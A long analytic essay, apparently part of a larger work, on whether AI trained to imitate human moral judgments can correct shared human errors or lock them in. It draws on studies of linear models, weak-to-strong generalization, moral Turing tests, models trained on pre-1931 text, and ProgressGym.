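The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the matching result for votes in 1785. If each of n judges (an odd number) independently reaches the right verdict with probability p, the majority is right with probability

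$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If judges decide independently and are each right 60% of the time, a majority of eleven is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each is right only 40% of the time, those figures fall to about 25% and 2%. An imitator that has learned from many judges who are right 60% of the time assigns the right verdict a probability of 60%. It does no better than they do if it samples its verdicts, but if it always gives the most likely one, it is in effect taking a majority vote among all of them and will almost never be wrong.

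That result requires the judges to err independently. Suppose instead that each judge is still right 60% of the time overall, but they all share a prejudice that affects a third of their cases.

| Cases | One judge is right | Majority of eleven is right |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds without the prejudice | 80% | 98.8% |
| One-third with it | 20% | 1.2% |
| All | 60% | 66.3% |

Voting raises overall accuracy slightly, but it leaves the people affected by the prejudice with almost no chance of a correct judgment. Without voting, one in five of them would have received one. Adding more judges can't raise overall accuracy above 66.7%.

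Shared errors can also reinforce each other. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), a paper on when language models can judge a group's perspective better than human annotators, discusses men who estimate how women would rate a harassing message. The men may think of too few of the women who are most sensitive to harassment, and may also start from their own higher threshold for offense. If each mistake lowers the estimate by 10 points, the estimate is 20 points too low and the squared error is 400, twice the 200 you would get by squaring each mistake separately and adding the results.

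Some moral failings vary from person to person, and a model of many people's decisions would average them out. For example, one manager may be harsher with whichever applicant she sees last before lunch. But if the managers all pass over applicants with foreign names, the model would too. The unrecognized errors in premise 2 are mostly of this shared kind, because when errors vary, people disagree with each other and somebody is likely to notice.

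### Models that beat the judge they copied

Even a single judge's verdicts vary somewhat at random, and a model that imitates the judge can remove some of that variation. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg used verdicts from 29 clinicians who had judged, from personality-test scores, whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician he fitted a linear model, a formula that weights and adds the test scores to best predict that clinician's verdicts. He didn't use the patients' real diagnoses to fit the models, so they only imitated the clinicians. The clinicians' verdicts had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses (1 would be perfect), while the models' verdicts averaged 0.31.

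Robyn Dawes found the same thing in 1971 with a committee that admitted graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon. The committee's ratings of applicants correlated at 0.19 with the faculty's later opinion of the same students, while ratings from a linear model of the committee correlated at 0.25.

The usual explanation is that a person judges similar cases differently from day to day, while a formula always gives the same answer for the same scores. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan later tried formulas that kept the right direction for each score but chose the weights at random. These reached 0.30 on Goldberg's patients, and equal weights reached 0.34. So the clinicians had mainly contributed the knowledge of which scores to use and whether each should raise or lower the prediction.

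A model of an ethicist could have the same advantage. MedEthEx, an early program by the Andersons and a colleague, learned to give advice on medical dilemmas from one ethicist's verdicts. According to *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, it only approximates what that ethicist would say and can't learn from two trainers who disagree. It may well be more consistent than the ethicist. Goldberg could check the diagnoses to see whether greater consistency meant greater accuracy, but there is no similar record of whether a patient's refusal of treatment ought to stand.

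Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied a harder decision in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Judges in New York City decide whether people who have been arrested wait for trial at home or in jail, and state law told them to consider the risk that a defendant would not return to court. The researchers trained a program on what defendants did after being released. In their simulation, the program could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed dates. Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers used differences in strictness between judges to estimate it.

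This program learned from outcomes, so it wasn't an imitator. However, Kleinberg and colleagues also built a model that only predicted the judges' own decisions, and it also did better than the judges, though by a smaller margin. Both comparisons measured performance with court records, which show who came back to court but not how great a risk of a missed hearing would justify jailing someone who hasn't been convicted.

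### A chess program trained on weak players

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether the same effect appears in the kind of network behind language models. They first proved that a model trained on several experts can't beat the best of them if it reproduces their mixture of answers exactly, because its average score is then the average of theirs. The proof assumes that every expert answers every kind of question equally often. Beating the best expert requires lowering the temperature setting, which shifts probability toward the most likely answers.

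Suppose three doctors each know one field perfectly and guess at random among four diagnoses in the other two. If cases from the three fields are equally common, each doctor is right half the time. In any given case, the specialist always names the right diagnosis and the other two each name it a quarter of the time. Averaged across the three doctors, the right diagnosis therefore has a probability of one half, and each wrong one has a probability of one sixth. An AI that copies the doctors by sampling from these probabilities will also be right half the time, but one that always gives the most likely diagnosis will never be wrong. If all three doctors had learned from the same faulty textbook, though, that second AI would repeat the textbook's mistakes every time.

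The researchers trained models on human games from Lichess, a chess site, to predict the next move from the text of the game. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and another only on games by players rated up to 1300. The models had no access to the board, the rules or any player's rating. At a temperature near zero, both played at a rating of about 1500. The researchers based these ratings on 300 games per model against Stockfish, a strong chess engine, set to three of its weaker levels.

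The improvement was concentrated in a few positions. By Stockfish's evaluation, lowering the temperature raised the 1000-rated model's average chance of winning only from 37.8% to 40.0%, but in some positions the gain was above five points. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the sensible move remains the most common one.

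A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a 1000-rated player is something like a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that a 1500-rated player isn't a 2000-rated player who makes random slips. In common positions, the stronger players' moves were less varied, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Players rated around 1500 may largely make the same mistakes as each other.

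The researchers claim only that the method removes errors, and say they have no evidence that it finds solutions beyond a human expert. Someone also has to choose a low temperature, and in chess, game results show that this is a good choice. A developer who did the same with moral judgments would be assuming that people's moral mistakes vary from person to person, and would have nothing like game results to check that assumption against.

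### Extrapolating from better and worse examples

A learner might do more than remove scatter if its examples were ranked by quality. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) introduced such a method, called T-REX. A program receives several attempts at a task, ranked from worst to best, and learns a reward that gives the better attempt in each pair the higher total, much as a reward model learns from raters' choices between two replies. A second program then learns by trial and error to maximize that reward. On Atari video games, the second program did significantly better than the player who had supplied the examples, even when the ranking contained modest mistakes.

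The examples come from a poor player, but the ranking shows the program which attempts are better. If each better attempt clears more of the screen, the program can infer that clearing the screen is the goal and clear more than the best attempt did. The game's score then shows whether it inferred correctly. The rankings needn't come from a person, since the method also worked when the program watched another learner improve and treated that learner's later attempts as better.

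People can often rank their own conduct in this way. The used-car seller knows which of his sales were more honest, even if none was entirely honest, and a system that extrapolated from his ranking might be more honest than he ever was. But extrapolation also amplifies errors that people share. If the hiring managers rank past decisions without foreign names near the top, the system may learn to exclude foreign names more strictly than any manager did. Such a system is also a reward maximizer, so it gives up the safety of staying close to what people do.

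### Strong students with weak teachers

Researchers at OpenAI asked what happens when the learner is more capable than whoever labels its examples. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), they had a small language model label examples and then trained a much larger one on those labels, mistakes included. They compared the result with the same large model trained on correct labels, and measured the share of the gap that it recovered:

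$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}$$

If a teacher is 60% accurate, and a student reaches 66% when trained on the teacher's labels but would reach 90% when trained on correct ones, the student has recovered 20% of the gap between 60% and 90%. On standard language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap, even when the teacher was very weak. On chess puzzles, larger students recovered less than smaller ones. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot reply people prefer, the task closest to moral judgment.

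A student model can surpass its teacher because it has already learned things the teacher hasn't. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines complementary knowledge as a possible explanation for how a student with 60% accuracy can learn from a teacher with 70% accuracy and reach 75%. The teacher's labels show the student what the task is, and the student answers using what it learned in pretraining. This could help with moral judgment, since a base model's training data includes the writings of abolitionists as well as slaveholders.

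*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) sets out another conjecture, that a model corrects errors in feedback because the simplest rule that fits the feedback is the one people intended. If raters reward honesty except when they are careless, "be honest" is a simpler rule than "be honest except when this rater isn't paying attention." But a shared prejudice is simple too. In hiring, for example, "prefer familiar names" is a shorter rule than a full account of what makes a good employee.

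Later work has found limits that match this difference. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves, for a simplified setting, that training on a weak teacher's biased labels doesn't converge on the truth, no matter how much data there is. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that the student often does worse than its teachers when the new examples differ in kind from the earlier ones. They got better results by learning how much weight to give each of several teachers. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a network to identify which weak labels to trust from a model's internal activity. This kind of training is least dependable on new questions, such as what people owe to a machine or a distant descendant, where better moral judgment would be most valuable.

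*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves that a student whose output depends linearly on its labels inherits the part of a teacher's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, two sets of teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. The theorem doesn't directly apply to fine-tuning a large language model, which isn't linear. If something similar holds, though, premise 2's errors would probably be inherited. A model that has read most of what people have written can represent a common prejudice, so training is unlikely to filter it out.

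They also prove that a developer can't always tell from unlabeled examples whether the student has improved on its teacher. In their example, training on one teacher's labels raises the squared error from 3.25 to 4.25 under one possible truth and lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25 under another, but everything the developer can observe is the same in both cases. A modest number of correctly labeled examples would settle the question, and in all these experiments the researchers had correct labels, which they hid from the student and used to grade it. In ethics, any "correct" labels would be the considered judgments of some group of people, who may share the teacher's error.

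### Giving the imitated person more time

Many bad decisions come from haste and ignorance. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed training a machine on better thinking than a person can manage alone, produced by combining solutions to easier parts of a problem. The version closest to imitation is imitative amplification, as defined in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). A person answers questions with help from a model. Engineers train the model to imitate these joint answers, then give the person the improved model and repeat the process.

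Suppose a city official has an afternoon to decide whether to close a clinic. She can ask the model how many patients have no car, whether nearby clinics have room, and what happened when another town closed one, and then weigh the answers. The next version of the model is trained to imitate the conclusions she reached with that help, so she can ask it harder questions. If she asks ten questions each time, after three rounds one answer from the model stands in for 111 pieces of her own reasoning, supported by 1,000 answers from the original model. In effect, the model imitates the official as she would be with many copies of herself and months to work.

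This could remove errors caused by lack of time, poor memory or not knowing a fact that somebody could look up. It could also reduce careless mistakes. If she makes them in one answer in ten, taking the majority answer of three copies working independently lowers the rate to 2.8%. But small failures of imitation can add up over so many steps. If each of the 111 steps is 99% reliable and the conclusion needs all of them, it will be sound only about a third of the time, unless the copies check each other's work.

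Amplification won't supply a question she would never think to ask. If it doesn't occur to her that some patients are homeless and appear in no city register, her copies won't think of it either, because they imitate her. It also won't change her view of whose health counts, unless that view conflicts with something else she believes. With a month to go through their files, the hiring managers could notice how they had been treating applicants with foreign names and stop, since they already think names shouldn't count. A planter with a thousand copies of himself might discover that his beliefs about liberty conflict with owning slaves, or he might produce a much longer defense of slavery.

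So amplification aims at what people would endorse on reflection, and how close it gets depends on the starting point of that reflection. Christiano and colleagues reported results only for algorithmic problems, where a program can check the answer.

### People often prefer a model's moral advice

Several studies seem to show that language models already make better moral judgments than ordinary people, and perhaps than experts. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked 68 undergraduates to explain why ten acts, such as robbing a stranger at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, were or weren't wrong. They paired the best human answer for each act with GPT-4's first attempt. The 286 American adults who judged the answers didn't know that a machine had written any of them. They rated GPT-4's answers as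 more virtuous, fair, trustworthy and intelligent, among other qualities, but saw no clear difference in compassion or bias.

When the researchers then revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair, 80% of the participants correctly identified the computer's answer more than half the time, so GPT-4 failed the original Moral Turing Test. But it passed a version that Allen and his colleagues had also proposed, in which participants judge which answer is more moral.

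Professional advisers haven't done much better than the undergraduates. In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) showed 404 people questions from ten advice columns, and the participants found ChatGPT's replies more balanced, complete and empathetic than the columnists'. Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* reports that their 900 evaluators rated the model's advice "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct."

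Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, also compared AI advice with Appiah's column, but included people with more training. They gave GPT-4 one of his replies as a sample of his style and had it answer 20 dilemmas he published after the model's release. Readers who didn't know the sources preferred GPT-4's advice in 57% of choices. The figure was 59.6% among people recruited online, 51.3% among business students and 55.5% among a panel of academics and clergy, though for the last two groups the difference from an even split could easily be chance. Other participants, who rated each piece of advice separately, gave the two sources about equal ratings.

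The advice had to overcome some distrust. In a further experiment with 642 people, those who hadn't yet seen any advice wanted the AI's help with only 27.4% of the dilemmas. Those who read both replies with the sources marked chose the AI's 46.8% of the time, and those who read them without the sources did so 53.7% of the time. (The wording of the question also changed, from whose advice people would want to which advice was more useful, so some of the first increase may not be due to reading the advice.)

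Style accounts for an unknown part of these results. In Aharoni's study, GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' averaged 324. A published reply to that study states its conclusion in its title, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025). *A moral Turing test* found that length, typing errors and the use of "I" affected how much people agreed with a moral justification, and that they agreed less when they believed a machine had written it. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that their participants judged the substance of the advice and its writing together. In four of their dilemmas, people liked the AI's advice less after seeing it. These were fairly unemotional questions, such as whether to move someone's unattended beach gear. Appiah said clearly what to do, while the model was more abstract.

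### Why approval can't show better judgment than the public's

Even if further experiments matched the style perfectly and people still preferred the model's advice, that would not prove the model had better moral judgment. Suppose the public is right about 90 of 100 moral questions and wrong, by large majorities, about the other 10. An adviser who repeats the majority view will please most people all 100 times, while one who is always right will please most people only 90 times. People would rate the worse adviser higher because of the 10 questions on which the better one could have taught them something.

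High ratings suggest that a model can apply the public's standards better than most of the public does. That would be the same kind of improvement over Aharoni's undergraduates that Goldberg's formulas were over his clinicians, but the ratings don't test whether the standards themselves are right.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told Scientific American that it was wrong to assume that the average verdict of crowd workers, reading quickly, is more reliable than Appiah's after long thought. His objection seems fair, but it holds only if long thought has brought Appiah closer to the truth, which is just as hard to check. If experts serve as the raters, the imitator is limited by their standards instead of the public's.

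A test of how well a model predicts public opinion has the same limit. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison of two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 situations with the average ratings from 940 people. The models' ratings rose and fell with people's but differed clearly in 52 of the 60 situations, and the models tended to rate good acts as better and bad acts as worse than people did. These differences are failures of prediction, but whether they are also failures of judgment depends on whether people are too lenient about bad acts, which can't be determined from their average rating.

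In *Learning When Not to Measure*, Rathje (2024) argues that people have an "ethical compass" that lets them break with a harmful culture, while language models learn only from the culture and from social feedback. He accepts that a model might develop such a compass without anyone building it in. If one did, both kinds of study would count its best judgments as errors.

### What could count as evidence

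One response is that there is no moral expertise for an imitator to acquire. *Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that plans for artificial moral experts assume such expertise is possible, which philosophers dispute. But even people who doubt that anyone is a moral expert usually think some judgments are worse than others, and a few ways of telling which are worse don't depend on what most people believe.

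Consistency is the easiest to test. *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* reports that an early version of ChatGPT argued both for and against sacrificing one life to save five, depending on how the researchers worded the question. Two contradictory answers can't both be right, so if an adviser reverses itself on 30% of reworded pairs, at least 15% of its answers are wrong. A tester can know this without knowing which ones. A model that contradicted itself less often than people do would avoid some of their errors. But someone can be consistently bigoted, so passing this test rules out little besides carelessness.

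Researchers have begun to evaluate more than models' moral verdicts. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues define moral competence as the ability to act according to moral principles. A tester could check this by stating a principle and seeing whether a system follows it in unfamiliar cases. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues ask whether models reason about morals or only sound as if they do. They sorted more than 600 responses from 13 models by psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to acting on principle. The stages classify a person's reasons, so two people who reach opposite verdicts can be at the same stage. Other language models did the sorting, so a bias toward mature-sounding prose could affect their classifications as well as the answers.

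Better evidence would come from a judgment that people reject at first and later have independent grounds to accept. For example, the outputs of a model trained only on text from before some date might favor the view that most people came to hold afterwards. A model might also produce an argument that people can check. Suppose a model's output includes the argument that the hiring managers' rule about two-year gaps is unfair because most of the gaps came from nursing a sick parent. The managers can check that against the applicants' own accounts. If they drop the rule after checking, their reason for doing so is equally good no matter who or what pointed it out.

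Persuasion can look the same, and Terwiesch told Scientific American that the appeal of a model's moral advice is hard to separate from its skill at delivering it. A test would therefore need to have the same model argue the other side equally hard to a second group of managers. If 40% of the first group gave up the rule and 38% of the rule's opponents in the second group came to accept it, the experiment would mostly have measured eloquence. If the argument against the rule still convinced people a month later, including those who wrote the rule, after they had heard the best case for keeping it, that would be some evidence that the model had judged better than they had. The evidence would be weaker if everyone involved shared a belief the argument relied on, such as that caring for a parent is a good excuse but caring for a friend is not.

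## Whether copying people blocks moral progress

Moral errors are hardest to notice when everybody shares them, and the philosopher Evan Williams argues that our society is probably committing some terrible ones. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), he first argues that most societies have done serious wrong on a large scale without realizing it, so ours probably has too. His second argument is that there are many ways to go wrong. A society has to decide whose suffering matters, what it owes to foreigners and to people not yet born, which punishments are just, and much else, and a bad enough mistake on any of these would be a catastrophe. If there were 20 such questions and we had an independent 95% chance of being right about each, we would have only about a 36% chance of being right about all of them.

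They probably aren't independent, since people who think carefully about prisons are more likely to think carefully about animals, and that would improve the odds. Someone could also answer the historical argument by pointing to our free press and universal suffrage, which help to expose mistakes. But an Athenian slaveholder could have said much the same about his city's open debates.

Williams concludes that finding our moral mistakes is urgent, and that we should save resources and stay flexible so we can change course quickly once we find them. If he is right, an imitator trained this year will copy some great wrong, as predicted in premise 3. Copying could also make that wrong harder to find or slower to correct.

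### Models trained only on old text

We can't check whether a chatbot has copied errors that our own society fails to recognize, but researchers can train a model on the writing of a society whose errors we now recognize. Several teams have built models like this, mostly for other purposes. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, the largest they know of, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including newspapers, patents and court decisions. Ranke-4B, from the University of Zurich, is a family of smaller models with cutoff years of 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946, according to a summary on daily.dev. In Broadstreet's *History LLMs*, the Zurich team describes one aim of such work as reconstructing "historical belief spaces."

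Levine and colleagues warn that talkie's output reflects the values of its texts and may offend people. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) compared its moral judgments with those of GPT-5.5, a current chatbot. They took 12 questions from Gallup polls and the General Social Survey, on subjects such as the death penalty, contraception and married women's paid work, and turned each into an unfinished sentence, such as "Marriage between a man and woman of different races is". They asked for a one-word judgment and then a reason, repeated this 25 times for each sentence, and kept one answer from the side that came up most often for each model. For mixed marriages, talkie's answer was "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage." The two models gave opposing answers for 10 of the 12 sentences.

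That looks like an instance of premise 3, but the typical gap between the models is presumably smaller than this figure, because the researchers chose contested subjects and drew some of them from questions on which public opinion had moved furthest. GPT-5.5 also differs from talkie in size and post-training. It took no side in nearly a third of the trial answers, so the researchers had to restrict its choices to get a verdict. A fairer comparison would use another model from talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*. That model has the same design as talkie and used the same amount of computing, but was trained on the modern web. Yakura and colleagues recommend this comparison for future work.

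They also checked talkie's answers against the oldest polls they could find, which date from 1936 to 1969. The answers matched the majority on five of the eight Gallup questions, while random guessing would be expected to match four. So talkie expresses views that were common in old books and newspapers, but it is a poor guide to what most people believed.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) gives a starker example of copied prejudice. It describes models trained from scratch on Polish text from before 1918. When the researchers entered the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia," a small model continued with a stock villain of the time, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. A larger one imitated a demographic report and invented its statistics. It put 700,000 foreign Jews in a province and, three lines apart, gave the province a total of 82,000. A neutral opening about news from Warsaw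 produced an ordinary birth notice. The researchers treat the antisemitic text as evidence that the model learned to imitate its sources, and they don't want to suppress it because historians need a faithful copy. Copying these prejudices would be a serious fault in a chatbot that advises the public.

### Later text, and missing voices

These experiments depend on keeping later writing out of the training data, which is difficult because an old book may have a modern introduction or a library may have recorded the wrong date. An earlier version of talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws, and the current version still has some information about the Second World War and the United Nations.

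In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) measured this leakage in several models. Under their more lenient scoring, the chat version of talkie showed knowledge of 53.3% of the events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. Their own model, TypewriterLM, was meant to stop at 1913 but produced an answer about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced this answer to a serial that had started before 1913. The library's records gave the year the series began, so later volumes passed the filter.

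If a model is trained on text from before 1913, a stray fact about 1964 is easy to catch. Luo and colleagues point out that later social values could leak in too, and that finding them would require eliciting particular answers and judging each one. If the model condemned racial segregation, that could be a moral insight drawn from the old texts, or it could come from one misdated magazine.

Post-training can also introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues taught talkie to converse partly by having Claude, a current AI model, score its replies, and they concede that this inevitably makes its behavior less true to the period. After this training, a smaller version wrote in bulleted lists. Yakura and colleagues say that the model behind their 12 verdicts had no such tuning, though people in their experiment chatted with a tuned version. Luo and colleagues were stricter, limiting each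 reply in their chat examples to words from a single pre-1913 passage, plus common function words such as "the".

Historians raise a more basic objection, which better filtering can't resolve. In *Silencing the Past* (1995), the anthropologist and historian Michel-Rolph Trouillot argued that power shapes which events people record, which records survive and which ones historians later use. Yakura and colleagues accept that this applies to talkie, since the surviving text overrepresents people who could write and get published. Books from Harvard's library collections make up almost 98% of TypewriterLM's training text. A housemaid in 1913 may have had firm opinions about how employers treated their servants, but she was much less likely than her employer to have written a book.

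People wronged by a social practice are often the first to object to it. If they can't publish, an AI trained to imitate people learns from a record in which the practice looks less controversial than it was.

### Criticism from within a culture

Even so, defenders of imitation can reply that old text contains a good deal of protest. In *Interpretation and Social Criticism* (1987), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argues that reformers rarely invent new moral standards. They usually interpret standards that their society already professes and show that its practice falls short. Even a selfish ruling class has to justify its power by claiming to serve everyone, and critics can then hold it to that claim. Michele Moody-Adams similarly argues in *The Idea of Moral Progress* (1999) that progress in moral belief is mostly a deeper grasp of concepts people already have, such as justice,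 and that progress in practice means making behavior and institutions fit them.

Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, did this in an 1852 speech. White Americans had invited him to celebrate the Fourth of July. He praised the principles of the Declaration of Independence, then asked what a holiday for liberty could mean to a slave.

If moral reform generally works like this, a model trained on human text learns the standards that reformers appeal to and many examples of how they appeal to them. The culture it copies would then include the means of correcting that culture, so imitating existing human behavior would be less conservative than the objection implies.

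Conversations with talkie provide a small test of this idea. Yakura and colleagues let 121 people question the model freely, and many asked about women, race and homosexuality. Participants often noticed that talkie endorsed equality in general but contradicted it when judging particular groups. Its output therefore contained the materials for criticism that Walzer would recognize, a standard and a practice that violates it. But the model didn't connect the two on its own; the connection came from participants, who had grown up after the reforms.

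Better models might notice more of the contradictions, since talkie is weak by current standards. A defender could add that most people in 1930 missed them too. But the much larger models in the dialect tests still made prejudiced judgments when nobody mentioned race, even though they had learned from web text containing many arguments against racism.

Moody-Adams's work suggests one reason to expect this. She has argued that people in unjust societies often practice "affected ignorance," choosing not to know what they could and should know. A planter who profits from slavery has a motive to avoid thinking about what liberty implies. A language model doesn't profit from slavery, so in principle it could draw the conclusion he avoids. But it is trained to predict what he wrote, and his writing already reflects that avoidance.

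Some reforms also seem to need more than an existing standard. In 1789 Jeremy Bentham wrote that the important question about animals is whether they can suffer, when most people thought cruelty to an ox mattered mainly because it hardened the person who did it or damaged property. Moody-Adams could say that Bentham had understood the old idea of cruelty more deeply. Perhaps he had, but almost any new moral idea will look like a deeper understanding of an old one if we describe it generously enough. For an AI that imitates people, how we classify Bentham's step matters less than whether the AI could take such a step when no author in its training data had.

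### The chronophone

Yudkowsky's thought experiment in *Archimedes's Chronophone* (2007) separates copying a conclusion from copying the method behind it. You can speak to Archimedes, the Greek mathematician, in the third century BC through a device that transmits the reasoning behind your words instead of the words themselves. He hears what that reasoning would produce in his own time. If you tell him that slavery is wrong, and you believe this because everyone you know does, he hears what everyone he knows believes, which is that slavery is normal. You can send him something surprising only if you arrived at it by a method that would also surprise the people around you.

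Models trained on old text come close to a working chronophone, because the same method, predicting what people write, gives different results depending on the year the text comes from. A model trained on text from before 1931 produces text that disapproves of interracial marriage. If a model trained on today's web produces text that approves of it, imitation did not cause the improvement. Earlier generations changed their minds, and the model copied the result. The same method will copy our mistakes just as faithfully on questions where we are still wrong.

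But people's writing also records how they reason. Douglass's speech sets out his reasoning step by step, and a model trained to predict the words of many such speeches may learn the reasoning as well as the conclusions. If so, it might produce a sound objection to a practice that nobody has yet criticized.

Researchers could test this by hiding one reform and keeping the others. For example, they could remove every text that objects to caning schoolchildren from an old collection, leave in the campaigns against slavery and the flogging of sailors, and then ask a model trained on the collection for objections to caning. If it produced a good argument from the period's own ideas about cruelty, it would have learned something of the method. Yakura and colleagues propose a series of models with cutoffs spread from 1900 to 2000, which would allow a looser test of whether a model trained only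 on text up to 1900 ever produces arguments that became common by 1950, though even one misdated magazine in the training data could spoil the result.

Even if a model passed, someone would still have to choose among its arguments. Like other reformers, supporters of eugenics in the early twentieth century appealed to accepted standards, such as public health and the welfare of children, and complained that society wasn't living up to them. They called for the forced sterilization of people they considered unfit, and many American states passed laws that allowed it. A model that has learned to write social criticism can presumably write arguments like theirs too.

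### Nine centuries of moral change

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worry about value lock-in, in which one period's values become so entrenched that later correction is unlikely. In *ProgressGym*, they propose a different approach, "progress alignment," which is training that takes account of how values change over time. They tried having a machine learn this from the record of past changes.

The researchers gathered 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022. They trained 18 models, two for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, using the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. Each model stands in for the people of its century. The researchers asked each model questions about its values and turned the answers into 19 numbers, such as how much weight it gave to fairness or loyalty. Two models count as similar if their lists of numbers, treated as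 vectors, point in nearly the same direction.

The researchers set three tasks for an AI system that moves through the centuries one at a time and learns from the answers of each century's model.

- In *follow*, the system has to match the values of the current century.
- In *predict*, it scores higher the closer it comes to the values of later centuries.
- In *coevolve*, the system's output also becomes training data for the model that represents people, so the influence runs both ways. The score depends on how close those simulated people come to the values of later centuries.

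The researchers tested a simple method that retrains the system on each century's preferences as they arrive, and two methods that project the trend forward. Each method used one of two kinds of preference training. The first relies on a separate reward model, like the procedure Ouyang and colleagues described. The second, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the system straight from the pairs of replies. Where they ran two variants, the table shows the better one. Higher scores are better.

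| Method | Follow, reward model | Follow, DPO | Predict, reward model | Predict, DPO | Coevolve, reward model | Coevolve, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain each century | 4.3 | 7.0 | 23.3 | 31.7 | 38.6 | 36.7 |
| First-order projection | 6.2 | 6.9 | 27.2 | 31.3 | failed | 36.5 |
| Second-order projection | 6.8 | 6.7 | 29.5 | 30.1 | failed | 39.0 |

The method that made no predictions scored best on the prediction task. Projection helped when training used a reward model and slightly hurt with DPO, except in the coevolve task, where second-order projection with DPO came out narrowly ahead. The two failures happened because training had damaged the system's ability to follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call the results "far from conclusive" and use them only to suggest hypotheses. The results may also be quite noisy. Under the printed formula, first-order projection repeats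 the latest century's preferences, so it should score the same as retraining. But with a reward model the scores differ widely, so either the program used another formula or repeated runs can vary by that much.

A deeper problem is that the 18 models may not represent their centuries at all. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models reflected historical trends in values only to a limited extent. This isn't surprising, because Llama 3 was trained on the modern web before any medieval text. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past Without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found that even after a modern model was trained further on old text, readers could still tell its imitations of period prose from the real thing. They tentatively concluded that researchers may need to train models on period writing from the start, as talkie's makers did. But far too little thirteenth-century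 writing survives to train such a model for that century.

The collection is also weighted toward legal documents, which make up about 69% of it by length, according to the researchers' own counts. Court records do show moral change, but lawyers have professional reasons for citing precedent, and their writing is an unrepresentative sample of what people believed.

### A trend in values need not be an improvement

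Even if better models solved all these problems and could predict the values of 2126 exactly, their makers would still have to decide whether those values were better than ours.

The arithmetic behind second-order projection shows why. Researchers record each century's choice between two replies as +1 or −1. If ω is that record, the method continues the latest change at the same rate:

$$\omega_{n+1}=2\omega_n-\omega_{n-1},\qquad \omega_{n+2}=3\omega_n-2\omega_{n-1}$$

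Suppose the model for one century preferred the reply that defends slavery (−1) and the model for the next preferred the reply that condemns it (+1). The preference rose by 2 in a century, so projecting it two more centuries gives the condemnation a weight of 5. A preference that stayed at +1 in both centuries keeps a weight of 1. The method therefore puts the most weight on whatever changed last. If the first model had condemned slavery and the second had defended it, the defense would get the weight of 5. Someone who used this method to extend the trend in American law between 1900 and 1930 would have expected forced sterilization to keep spreading.

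Qiu and colleagues say that they take a value-neutral approach, with no prior assumption about which way progress runs. They don't list any values as good, but they describe their scores for predicting and coevolving as measures of progress, and both scores are higher for closeness to later centuries. That assumes later values are better, at least on the whole. Many people would agree about the past few centuries, for reasons such as the end of legal slavery. But they would be making a moral judgment about what changed, which the dates alone can't support, just as a count of liars can't show whether lying is wrong.

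A defender might say that change tends toward improvement because bad practices give people a lasting reason to object that good ones don't. This is plausible when the victims can speak, organize and vote. It is much less convincing for animals or future generations, and Williams's second argument suggests that some of our worst mistakes may concern those who cannot object.

### How copying could slow change down

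In the coevolve task, the model and the people it learns from influence each other, and people who worry about lock-in think the same could happen outside a simulation. People write down what they believe, and a developer trains a model on it. Other people ask the model for advice, and some come to agree with its answers. They then write posts, essays and emails, sometimes with the model's help, and the developer trains the next model on those. After a few rounds, some of what the model learns about human opinion comes from earlier models' output.

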